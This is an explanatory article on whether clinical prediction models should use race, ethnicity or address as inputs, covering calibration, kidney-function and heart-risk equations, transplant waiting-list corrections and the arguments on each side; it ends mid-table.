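# Race, Ethnicity and Address as Inputs to Clinical Prediction Models

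## Clinical prediction models and how race came to be in them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as a heart attack, a failed transplant or death in hospital. Doctors use these models to decide whom to treat, screen or refer, and health systems use them to allocate scarce care. Some widely used American models include the patient's recorded race or ethnicity as an input. Some also include the patient's address, usually through a deprivation index, which scores an area's social and economic disadvantage. The present dispute over these inputs dates from 2020, when Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones asked doctors in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (*New England Journal of Medicine*) to reconsider thirteen tools that adjust their results by race.

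### From a patient's data to a decision

One everyday use of clinical prediction models is deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. To decide whether a healthy 55-year-old should start one, a doctor enters age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and kidney function into a set of equations called PREVENT-ASCVD, which estimate the chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A result of 6% means that about six of every 100 people with the same entries are expected to have one in that time.

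Someone then has to set a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which doctors offer treatment, screening or extra care. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes the thresholds in the American guideline of March 2026. Doctors should recommend a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and a high-intensity statin at 10% or more. Between 3% and 5%, they should discuss a statin with the patient. Below 3%, they mostly advise on lifestyle, unless the patient's LDL cholesterol is high (160 to 189 mg/dL) or the thirty-year risk reaches 10%. A doctor should therefore recommend a statin to the 55-year-old at 6% risk, but probably would not if the risk were 2.5%.

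A treatment threshold applies only to the model it was set for. The new equations give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the Pooled Cohort Equations, the calculator they replaced, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), and a 3% cutoff on the new scale includes about as many American adults as a 5% cutoff did on the old one. Who qualifies for treatment also depends on the guideline's rules for using the model. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports researchers' estimate that nearly 25 million more adults now qualify for a statin than under the previous guideline. The largest increase is among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk and a raised thirty-year risk.

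For decisions that doctor and patient share, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, set the risk threshold at the point where the expected benefit of acting equals the expected cost. On average, people whose true risk is above the threshold gain from treatment, and people below it lose. An inaccurate risk estimate harms people by putting them on the wrong side of the threshold.

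### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome. Of the people a model gives a 10% risk, about 10% should go on to have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags as above the risk threshold. If it flags 80 of the 100 people who later have a heart attack, its sensitivity is 80%.

A model can be well calibrated for a whole population but badly calibrated for groups within it. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of an outcome for each person in two groups of 1,000, and the outcome occurs in 50 people in the first group and 150 in the second. The predictions match the overall rate of 10%, but they overestimate risk in the first group, where the rate is 5%, and underestimate it in the second, where the rate is 15%.

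| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Outcomes the model predicts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Outcomes that occur | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Observed rate | 14% | 6% | 10% |

Overall calibration is perfect, with 200 events predicted and 200 observed, but the model underestimates risk in group A and overestimates it in group B. With a treatment threshold of 12%, nobody gets treatment, although group A's real rate is above the threshold. At 8%, everybody gets it, including 1,000 people in group B, whose real rate is below the threshold. Comparing sensitivity would not reveal the problem either, because it is 0% in both groups at the higher threshold and 100% in both at the lower one.

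Adding group membership as an input would fix this model, which could then predict 14% for one group and 6% for the other. An input that measures whatever causes the difference would also fix it, if the developers knew the cause and had data on it. When the groups are defined by race, developers often lack that knowledge or data, and much of the dispute is about what to do in the meantime.

### Race and ethnicity in a health record

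The "race" that a model uses is an entry in the patient's record. Sometimes the patient ticks a box, and sometimes a clerk or nurse fills it in, either by asking the patient or by judging from appearance. The entries vary in quality. American health systems commonly use the categories of the federal Office of Management and Budget. For years these consisted of five races and two ethnicities (Hispanic or Latino, and not), asked about in separate questions, which the office combined into one in 2024. The office has stated that the categories have no anthropological or scientific basis.

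The US National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct that people devised to describe and rank one another. It defines ethnicity as a social category too, for people with a similar national or regional background and a common culture and history. Ancestry is a person's line of descent, and genetic ancestry is the part of it that a laboratory can estimate from DNA.

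The difference matters when a doctor uses race to guess whether a patient carries a gene variant. The variant HLA-B\*5801 is associated with a severe and sometimes deadly skin reaction to allopurinol, a gout drug. The American College of Rheumatology recommended testing for it in patients who identify as Southeast Asian or African American, among whom it is more common. But the National Academies point out that its frequency varies considerably even within Switzerland. Race or ethnicity can change the estimated probability that a patient carries the variant, but a genetic test is needed to find out.

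Some in medicine do not accept that race is purely social. In 2021 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal body, asked for comments on race in clinical algorithms, and Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, analyzed the 42 responses. One professional organization wrote that people still cluster genetically into continental groups consistent with the usual racial categories. Vyas and colleagues cite studies that find more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. Both can be true, because groups can differ on average even when most of the variation lies within them. In that case, race is a weak guide to any one gene in any one patient.

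### Three uses of race data

People who argue about "race in algorithms" may have in mind an input, a check on results, or a tool for training.

A race-aware model takes recorded race or ethnicity as an input, and a race-blind model does not. Any input to a race-blind model may still act as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about something not in the model, such as race. Race-aware models usually include race through a race adjustment, a term or multiplier that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. For instance, the older kidney equations multiplied the result for Black patients by a fixed factor.

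The 2007 calculator for vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean estimated the chance that a vaginal delivery would succeed by adding weighted inputs on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It subtracted 0.671 for a Black woman and 0.680 for a Hispanic woman. Subtracting 0.671 roughly halves the odds, so a woman who would otherwise have had a 70% chance came out at 54%. Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should do for a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic. Applying both subtractions would lower the same 70% to 38%, and the guidelines did not cover this case.

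Race data can also be used to check a model's results without being an input to the model. Stratified evaluation measures a model's performance separately in each racial or ethnic group, and it is the core of a fairness audit, a review of whether a model serves groups unequally. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes a study in which Lucas and colleagues ran four models predicting 30-day readmission on data from 112,077 patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer, then compared the errors by race. The error rates differed significantly between groups in all four models. But when the researchers applied the four-fifths rule, a screening test from American employment law that compares how often two groups get the favorable prediction, the models passed when Black patients were compared with White patients and failed only for a mixed "Other" category.

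Finally, developers can use race while they build a model. They can give more weight to records from a group that is scarce in the data, or refit the model until its errors are more alike across groups. They can also train a separate model for each group, as *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* did. Its pooled model consistently underestimated risk for Black patients, while the separate models were well calibrated in each group. Separate models bring race back as an input, though, because a doctor has to know the patient's race to pick the right one. Doctors can use a model trained on weighted records without entering the patient's race.

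Studies of this kind often include very few patients. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* trained a model on racially imbalanced data to detect cancer from blood samples. In testing, the model gave healthy African Americans lower cancer scores than other healthy people, which is good evidence of a skew. It also seemed worse at distinguishing African American patients with cancer from those without, but that comparison is almost worthless because the test set had only 68 African Americans, about three of whom had cancer.

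A hospital that deletes race from its data to keep it out of a model can no longer use those data to check how well the model works for each racial group.

### How race adjustments spread

Race adjustment is older than the prediction models. In the mid-19th century, John Hutchinson invented the spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, describe what followed in the United States. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, measured lung function about 20% lower in enslaved Black people than in free White people and presented this as proof that they were fit for slavery. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller rebutted such reasoning, to little effect. In 1974, researchers reported a 13% difference in lung function between Black and White asbestos workers without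 properly accounting for how the two groups lived, and a modified version of that figure went into spirometers and their software worldwide. Most spirometers came to set expected lung capacity 10% to 15% lower for Black patients and 4% to 6% lower for Asian patients, often without the doctor's knowledge.

Most of the later adjustments came from routine model building. Developers collected records of patients whose outcomes they knew, used regression to find which characteristics were associated with the outcome, and kept those, often including race. They also hoped to correct for studies dominated by White people. The American Council on Science and Health's *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?* quotes the news site STAT as saying that risk predictions mostly reflected White patients until the 1990s, when the National Institutes of Health began to require race data in research,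 and that developers thought adding race would make predictions fit other patients better.

Few model developers could say what race stood for in their models. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept race in its heart surgery risk calculator because it was associated with outcomes, "although we do not know the underlying mechanism".

### The 2020 article and the positions since

Vyas and colleagues published their article online in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic and weeks after the murder of George Floyd, when American medicine was already talking about racism. They grant that the developers followed "a defensible empirical logic", but argue that a correlation between race and an outcome is only descriptive, and that a tool that guides care needs some account of why the correlation exists. If genes explained it, different coefficients for different groups might be right. Vyas and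 colleagues think such cases are very unlikely and suspect that the differences more often reflect the effects of racism on health, which an adjustment would then treat as fixed. They want to keep race in descriptive statistics, and they ask of any adjustment whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequities.

Their thirteen examples come from eight specialties, and the race adjustments raise estimated risk in some and lower it in others. A score for patients in hospital with heart failure adds three points for anyone who is not Black, so Black patients look less likely to die and may get less attention. The heart surgery calculator raises the estimated risk of death in a low-risk bypass from 0.492% to 0.586% when the patient is Black, which could steer surgeons away from operating. The increase is nearly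 20% in relative terms but less than one extra death per thousand operations, so it seems unlikely that many surgeons would refuse a patient over it.

The article gives much less evidence of measured harm. For most of the tools, its claims about what doctors may do are inferences from the direction of the adjustment. It has stronger evidence on the STONE score for kidney stones, which gave three of its thirteen points for not being Black. Researchers who tested the score on other patients found that race did not predict stones. The article's list of tools, which it describes as partial, also leaves out the older statin calculator. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an overview by a health policy research group, includes it. That calculator's adjustment gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same entries, so more of them qualified for a statin. The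 PREVENT equations that replaced it do not use race, but ancestry can still affect the decision. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) lists "higher-risk ancestry" among the things doctors should weigh for patients at borderline risk.

Robeznieks reported in *Why clinical algorithms fall short on race* that the article prompted Richard Neal, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, to take up the question. The same year, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for a review. Several specialties have since replaced their adjusted formulas. Abdalla, James, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race from a model is not enough, because the data behind it still carry the old biases.

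Researchers now hold three main positions on whether these models should include race. Some, most prominently Vyas and colleagues, would leave it out, arguing that race is a poor stand-in for biology and that adjusting for it can turn the effects of racism into a reason to give some patients less care. Others, such as Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, would keep it in, arguing that it can make predictions more accurate, particularly when the other data are less reliable for some groups than for others. Still others would judge each model by its results in each group, since including race can be beneficial, neutral or harmful, as the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (2023) put it.

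## The case for leaving race and ethnicity out

The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) describes racism as "an important influence on a person's health", while race itself is not. The department argues that racism harms the health of people of color by keeping them from good housing, food and medical care and exposing them to daily stress. If so, a race term in a model stands in for causes that the developers did not measure, and it will be accurate only as long as the relationship between race and those causes stays the same.

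A race term also gives everyone in the group the same correction. A Ghanaian nurse who moved to Chicago last year and a retired steelworker whose family has lived there for a century get the same adjustment if both tick "Black". Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that explaining risk by race alone overlooks the interplay of genes and environment and hinders individualized care. Some doctors fear that removing race would make care less personal. The Digital Medicine Society, which publishes a toolkit for hospitals that want to retire race-based tools, responds that doctors should tailor treatment using the most relevant evidence-based factors. Age and smoking terms also apply group averages and are widely accepted, so the use of averages is not enough reason to exclude race. The objection is stronger for race because people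 within one racial category differ so much in ancestry and circumstances.

Opponents of adjustment also say that it can present inequality as biology. Black and Latino women in the United States have more first cesareans and fewer vaginal births after a cesarean than White women, and the NYC Health Department attributes this to structural and health inequities. Because of this pattern, the 2007 calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean gave them a lower predicted chance of success, which gave doctors a reason to advise another cesarean. If doctors did so, later records would show fewer vaginal births among these women, as the calculator had predicted. In a survey that the department cites, about one in five certified nurse-midwives said the calculator had discouraged or stopped patients from trying a vaginal birth.

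Race can also be awkward to ask about and hard to record correctly. LaShyra Nolen, a hospital doctor in Boston, describes in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* how the old heart-risk calculator asked "Black, White, or other?" at the end of a visit. Nolen had to guess or ask, because race was hard to find in the record and there was no time to discuss why it mattered. This is a doctor's account, and patients may feel more or less discomfort. The recording problem is easier to establish. Brazilian kidney and laboratory specialists point out in *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice* that a race term has no correct setting for people who identify as multiracial or decline to answer, and that staff sometimes assign race by skin tone, hair or even social status. About one in seven babies born in the United States is now multiracial, according to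 the NYC Health Department.

### How the kidney equation used race

Opponents most often cite the estimate of kidney function. Doctors express kidney function as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. They can measure it by injecting a marker substance and timing how fast the body clears it, but this is slow and costly. Laboratories therefore calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. Muscle mass and diet also affect creatinine, so the equations include age and sex.

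The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the race adjustment in estimates of kidney function to a 1999 equation that relied on studies with few Black patients. Those studies had found higher creatinine in Black people than in others with the same measured kidney function. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, which Horsfall and colleagues call a conjecture. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues add that the studies did not account for diet. American laboratories later adopted the 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), which multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

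For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation gave an eGFR of 18 if he was White and 21 if he was Black. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Primary Care's Role in Eliminating Inequities in Kidney Transplant*, doctors should consider referring a patient for a transplant when eGFR falls below 30, and a patient can join the waiting list and start to accrue waiting time when it falls below 20. Only the White man could join the list. A Black patient's result reached 20 when the unadjusted figure had fallen to about 17.3, which takes an extra 16 months in someone losing two points a year.

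Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, examined this delay in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The participants' estimates fell below 20 sooner without the race coefficient, as they had to, because removing a multiplier above one lowers every result. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, and on that question the evidence against the multiplier is weaker than its opponents often suggest.

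A later analysis, *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates*, compared the adjusted estimates with direct measurements in 1,422 people with kidney disease. The estimates were too high by an average of 4.0 points for Black participants whose measured function was below 45, and by 3.2 points for everyone else in that range. Sorting people by measured function produces some error of this kind, because some people in the low group happened to measure low that day and their estimates tend to be higher. When the researchers sorted people by their estimate instead, the estimates for Black participants below 45 were too low by 0.7 points. This second comparison is closer to a doctor's situation, since a doctor normally has only the estimate. The multiplier was about right on average in this American group.

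The ethnicity adjustment was badly wrong in Britain. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* used 1,888 hospital measurements, about one in seven of them from Black patients. With the adjustment, the CKD-EPI equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients by 19.7 points. Without it, the error was 2.4 points. The adjustment was based on data from African Americans, and whatever it captured about them did not hold for Black people in Britain. This is better evidence for removal than the American comparisons, because it shows the adjustment failing in a population with a different history.

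### The 2021 refit and the error it moved

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that it worked for ten months and weighed each alternative on accuracy, ease of adoption and consequences for care, among other things. Some hospitals had already removed the multiplier and given Black patients the value calculated for non-Black patients. The task force rejected this approach and recommended a refit equation, whose developers had re-estimated all the other coefficients from the same data without race. With the refit equation, the 55-year-old man gets an eGFR of 19, whatever his race.

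The developers had tested the options against measured kidney function in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The errors below are medians, in milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface.

| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Gap | Estimates within 30% of measured (Black / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
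| 2009 creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine refit, no race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone, no race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

Critics of removing race say the refit only shifted error from one group to another, and on this evidence they are right about creatinine. The refit's error for Black patients is half what it would be if the multiplier were simply deleted, but its error for everyone else is about as large, in the opposite direction. The gap between the groups' errors is more than twice what it was with race in the equation. When the developers varied the share of Black people in the data from none to all, each group's error changed but the gap did not. Age,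 sex and creatinine do not contain the information needed to close the gap, so refitting a race-free creatinine equation can only change how the error is divided between the groups.

The choice affects people near a threshold. A 55-year-old White man whose old estimate was 19 now gets just over 20 and can no longer join the transplant list on that result. The developers project that the refit raises the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lowers it among other American adults from 11.7% to 10.3%. That is about 600,000 more Black patients and three million fewer patients of other races. The NYC Health Department cites a much larger estimate of 3.3 million more Black people with stage 3 disease, but that estimate is for deleting the multiplier, which the task force did not recommend. Even for deletion, the developers' figures imply only about 1.2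 million more Black adults below the stage 3 cutoff of 60.

Supporters of the refit can reply that errors of about four points are small beside the 30% margin that doctors often accept, and that the share of estimates within that margin is now almost the same in both groups. They can also argue that a late diagnosis may do more harm than an early one among Black Americans, who are more than three times as likely as White Americans to have kidney failure. This is a reasonable argument about whose errors matter more, but it no longer rests on accuracy. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because doctors withhold some drugs when kidney function is poor. White patients can still be harmed, too, when their disease goes undiagnosed.

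### Measuring the cause instead

The best answer is to replace creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein that also rises as the kidneys fail but depends less on muscle. The cystatin C equation in the table has never included race, and its error is under one point in both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled the available studies and found similar average errors, 0.5 points too high in Black participants and 0.1 too low in others. For creatinine equations, the errors in Black participants ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 too low, depending on the equation and the study.

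Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for an alternative to the race term using data on race, genetic ancestry, creatinine and cystatin C from 1,248 adults with kidney disease. According to the *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial on their study and the refit, quoted in Physician's Weekly, including race as a predictor affected neither bias nor agreement with measured function when cystatin C was used. This supports removing race where the argument most needs support, because if race adds nothing once a laboratory runs a second test, it had been standing in for whatever made creatinine misleading. *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, by Pottel, Björk and colleagues, presents an equation that omits sex as well as race and improved accuracy in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa.

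Cystatin C alone produces more large errors than cystatin C combined with creatinine, and the combined equation still has a gap of three points. Most laboratories have long run creatinine as the routine test, and the developers of the 2021 equations called for faster and cheaper cystatin C testing. *CYSTATIN C* explains that Europe's federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation without the Black multiplier, partly because Black people are a smaller share of the population there, and recommended more use of cystatin C. The British measurements suggest that dropping the multiplier reduces accuracy only a little for Black patients in Britain, whereas dropping it in the United States left an error of seven points. *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate*, a study from May 2026, found that even with the newer equations, age, sex and ethnicity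 still predicted how far off the estimates were.

Developers made the same kind of substitution in the calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean. In 2021 they replaced race and ethnicity with a history of chronic hypertension, which Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues say explained the differences in risk for Black and Hispanic women. Doctors can check for and treat hypertension. Some New York hospitals still declined to build the new version into their records systems because they thought it kept some bias. One concern they discussed was that a higher body mass index lowers the predicted chance of success, which may also raise cesarean rates among Black and Latino women.

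Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues object to using race as a stand-in for biology, but would accept it in an algorithm designed to offset the effects of racism. Their example is a 2014 change to the kidney waiting list, which let waiting time count from the start of dialysis if that came before listing. The change helped Black patients, who often spent longer on dialysis before joining the list, although race is not part of the rule.

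### Giving waiting time back

Replacing the race-based equation did not help patients whom it had already delayed. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function for new registrations, but *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this left out Black patients already on the list. In 2023 OPTN required every kidney transplant program to identify Black candidates on its list whom the race-based equation had disadvantaged and apply for extra waiting time for them. Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), programs must still tell newly registered candidates about the policy.

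Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the corrections in a March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HealthDay (2026) reports that they compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 transplant candidates. More than 21,000 Black candidates had received extra time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. BlackDoctor.pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* gives a total of 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years each, so a minority must have gained much more than the median. Of those who received extra time, 7,484 got a kidney during the study period.

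Many of those 7,484 would have received a kidney anyway. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* estimates that the policy itself led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study compared periods and did not randomize anyone, so other changes at the same time could explain some of the increase. Pranav Garimella, a kidney specialist at the University of California, San Diego, told HCPLive that the gain did not reduce transplants among people of other races. But kidneys are scarce, and moving some people up a queue moves others down, so other candidates probably lost some transplants. They outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so a loss spread across them would be hard to detect.

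The Inquirer reported that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction, a finding that surprised Khazanchi. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* shows a likely reason. Of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center, 109 got time back and 104 could not because the required laboratory records were missing. The rest had already received a kidney, left the list or died. To get time back, patients need an old blood test showing that their kidney function had already fallen far enough, and those who saw a doctor late are the least likely to have one. The policy also did not help patients who never reached the list, which Garimella considers the harder problem.

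### The heart-risk equations

PREVENT, the set of heart-risk equations that replaced the race-adjusted Pooled Cohort Equations, is the largest attempt to build a model without race from the start. According to HealthDay's *AHA* (2023), Sadiya Khan and colleagues derived the equations from 3,281,919 American adults in 25 datasets and tested them on another 3,330,085 from 21 others. The participants were 30 to 79 years old and had no known cardiovascular disease. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian, and that their records dated from 1992 to 2022. The equations use kidney function along with the usual risk factors, and doctors can add a measure of blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and a deprivation index. These measurements of the patient's body and neighborhood may therefore capture some of what race had stood for.

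The new equations, PREVENT, predict much better than the old ones. The usual test is the calibration slope, which is 1.0 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk and lower when the model exaggerates high risks. Among US veterans, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues) found slopes of 1.09 for all cardiovascular disease and 1.15 for heart attack and stroke, against 0.51 for the old equations, with similar results across racial and ethnic groups. In 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* found that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's slopes were close to 1.0 in all of them. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and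 colleagues, 2024) also found PREVENT better at predicting deaths in national survey data.

These comparisons don't show that removing race improved accuracy, although Nolen concludes in Undark that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate". Much of the improvement probably comes from newer and far larger data, because the old equations were based on people who joined studies between 1968 and 1990 and overestimated risk for White patients too. To measure the effect of removing race, researchers would have to fit PREVENT with and without it on the same patients.

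PREVENT's errors also differ by group. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026) reports mean calibration, a ratio that is 1.00 when predicted and observed events match overall. It was 0.84 for White patients, 1.18 for Asian patients and 0.86 for Pacific Islanders, so the model erred in opposite directions for White and Asian patients. A single "Asian" term would have overcorrected some Asian patients and undercorrected others, because the ratio ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asians to 1.39 for Koreans. These errors could support including race, but a race-aware model would need much finer categories than most health records contain.

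In March 2026 the American cholesterol guideline adopted PREVENT, and the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) tells doctors to use it in place of the old equations. PREVENT's estimates are so much lower that the change would have taken many people off statins if the thresholds had stayed the same. A patient whom the old equations put at 7.5%, the former cutoff for treatment, comes out at roughly 4% under PREVENT. But the guideline also lowered the cutoffs. Borderline risk now begins at 3% instead of 5%, as EBSCO notes, so this patient would discuss a statin with the doctor, and overall more adults qualify than before.

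The effect on Black patients is harder to call an improvement. The old adjustment qualified more of them for statins, and a race-free model removes that extra eligibility. Supporters can reply that the old equations overestimated risk in Black patients too, so some of the extra treatment went to people who did not need it. Still, the usual complaint that adjustments withhold care does not apply here, because this one gave a disadvantaged group more preventive care.

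### The removal campaigns and their results

Medical societies had endorsed most of the adjusted tools, and they have led the effort to remove race from them. In 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics decided to remove race from all its clinical algorithms and guidelines. One had rated Black children as less likely to have urinary tract infections, which Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues blame for delayed or inadequate treatment. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the new birth calculator in December 2021, and the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations for lung function in 2023. The American Medical Association has called for an end to the misuse of race in algorithms, Medical Xpress (2024) reports. In 2024 the Council of Medical Specialty Societies announced grants to help its members review their tools. "Inaction is unacceptable," Helen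 Burstin of the council said at a meeting, according to Healio (2024). The stated aim, however, was to remove "inappropriate" uses of race, which would allow other uses to remain.

Two city coalitions have tried to put these recommendations into practice. In New York, the health department and a group of hospital systems formed a coalition in 2021, and the systems chose which of the kidney, lung and birth tools to work on. By November 2023, all six systems working on the kidney equation had dropped race, but only one of the three working on lung tests had done so in any of its hospitals, partly because the change can require expensive new machines. None of the seven working on births still used the race-based calculator. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* reports that a Philadelphia coalition, which a health insurer convened in 2023, has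 ended race adjustments in kidney, lung and birth tools and in guidelines for anemia in pregnancy. It has ten more tools on its list, including the breast cancer and heart surgery calculators.

Elsewhere, health systems' adoption of the 2021 kidney equation is still uneven five years after its release, as a panel of clinicians discusses in *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and leading pharmacy organizations had to urge the country to use race-free estimates when choosing and dosing drugs. The California Health Care Foundation blames divided responsibility, since doctors, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the process and none can finish it alone.

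The coalitions know less about what happened to patients. Philadelphia's coalition reports that the new kidney equation moved more than 721 patients onto or up the transplant list and that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. It gives no comparison with earlier years or other cities, and national rules required the same corrections everywhere, so the coalition's contribution is unclear. In New York, most health systems were still evaluating the change at the end of 2023, and the health department describes the results it had received as mostly anecdotal. Researchers at SUNY Downstate recalculated the kidney function of Black patients and found that a notable share moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease, a direct result of the new equation's lower estimates.

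Two New York systems reported fewer cesareans overall since they started work on the birth calculator, but they had also changed how they counseled patients. At one large system, 23% of the staff who answered a survey did not know that race had been removed from the calculator. Patients had trouble with the changes too. One insisted that a lower kidney score could not be good news and accepted it only after several visits.

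## The case for keeping race and ethnicity in

People who want to keep race in clinical prediction models mostly accept that it is a social category, and that racism and poverty cause much of the difference in illness between groups. But the difference is real whatever its cause. They argue that until models include measures of those causes, a model without race will give inaccurate risk estimates for the people those causes affect.

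Leaving race out of a model causes the largest errors for minority patients. Suppose that 90% of patients have a 5% risk of an illness, the other 10% have a 12% risk, and only race distinguishes the two groups. A race-blind model predicts 5.7% for everyone, which is 0.7 points too high for the majority and 6.3 points too low for the minority. Each group's error equals the gap between the groups' risks multiplied by the other group's share of patients, so the smaller group always has the larger error. If the minority has the higher risk, its members miss out on treatment or screening, even though removing race was often meant to protect them. The errors are usually smaller in real models, because other inputs carry some of the same information.

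### Why more information cannot hurt on average

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani give the most exact version of the argument in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, a 2022 working paper later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. They imagine a doctor choosing between two treatments, A and B, without knowing whether the patient has an illness. The doctor knows some facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure, and the probability of illness among people who share them. For each treatment, the doctor weights the results with and without the illness by their probabilities, then picks the treatment with the better expected result.

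Now the doctor learns one more fact, such as the patient's recorded race, and the probability of illness changes with it. The doctor can repeat the calculation for each group separately. In any group, the best treatment for that group is at least as good for its members as the treatment that looked best for everyone together, because the doctor is free to stick with the old choice. If A(z) and B(z) are the expected results of the two treatments in group z, then

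mean of max(A(z), B(z)) ≥ max(mean of A(z), mean of B(z)).

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. The two sides are equal when the same treatment is best in every group. Otherwise, the gain is the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by their average improvement. The same proof applies to any fact that changes the probability of illness, not just race, even if doctors record it imperfectly.

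Suppose 1,000 patients are alike in every predictor except race. In one group of 400, the risk of a heart attack is 12%, and in the other group of 600, it is 5%. Doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 7.5%. A race-blind model gives everyone the average risk of 7.8%, so doctors treat all 1,000. A race-aware model gives each group its own risk, so doctors treat only the 400, and the 600 avoid a treatment that would on average do them more harm than good.

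The gain can be measured in units, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who would otherwise have a heart attack. A treatment threshold of 7.5% then implies that the side effects, expense and trouble of treating any one person amount to a burden of 0.075 units. Treating all 1,000 people gives 78 units of benefit and 75 of burden, a net benefit of 3. Treating only the 400 gives 48 units of benefit and 30 of burden, a net benefit of 18. The difference of 15 units comes from not treating the other 600, for each of whom treatment would be a net loss of 0.025 units.

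In this example the higher-risk group gets treatment either way. With slightly different numbers, that group bears the harm.

| Share of patients at 12% risk | Threshold | Race-blind estimate | Treated without race | Treated with race | Gain per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
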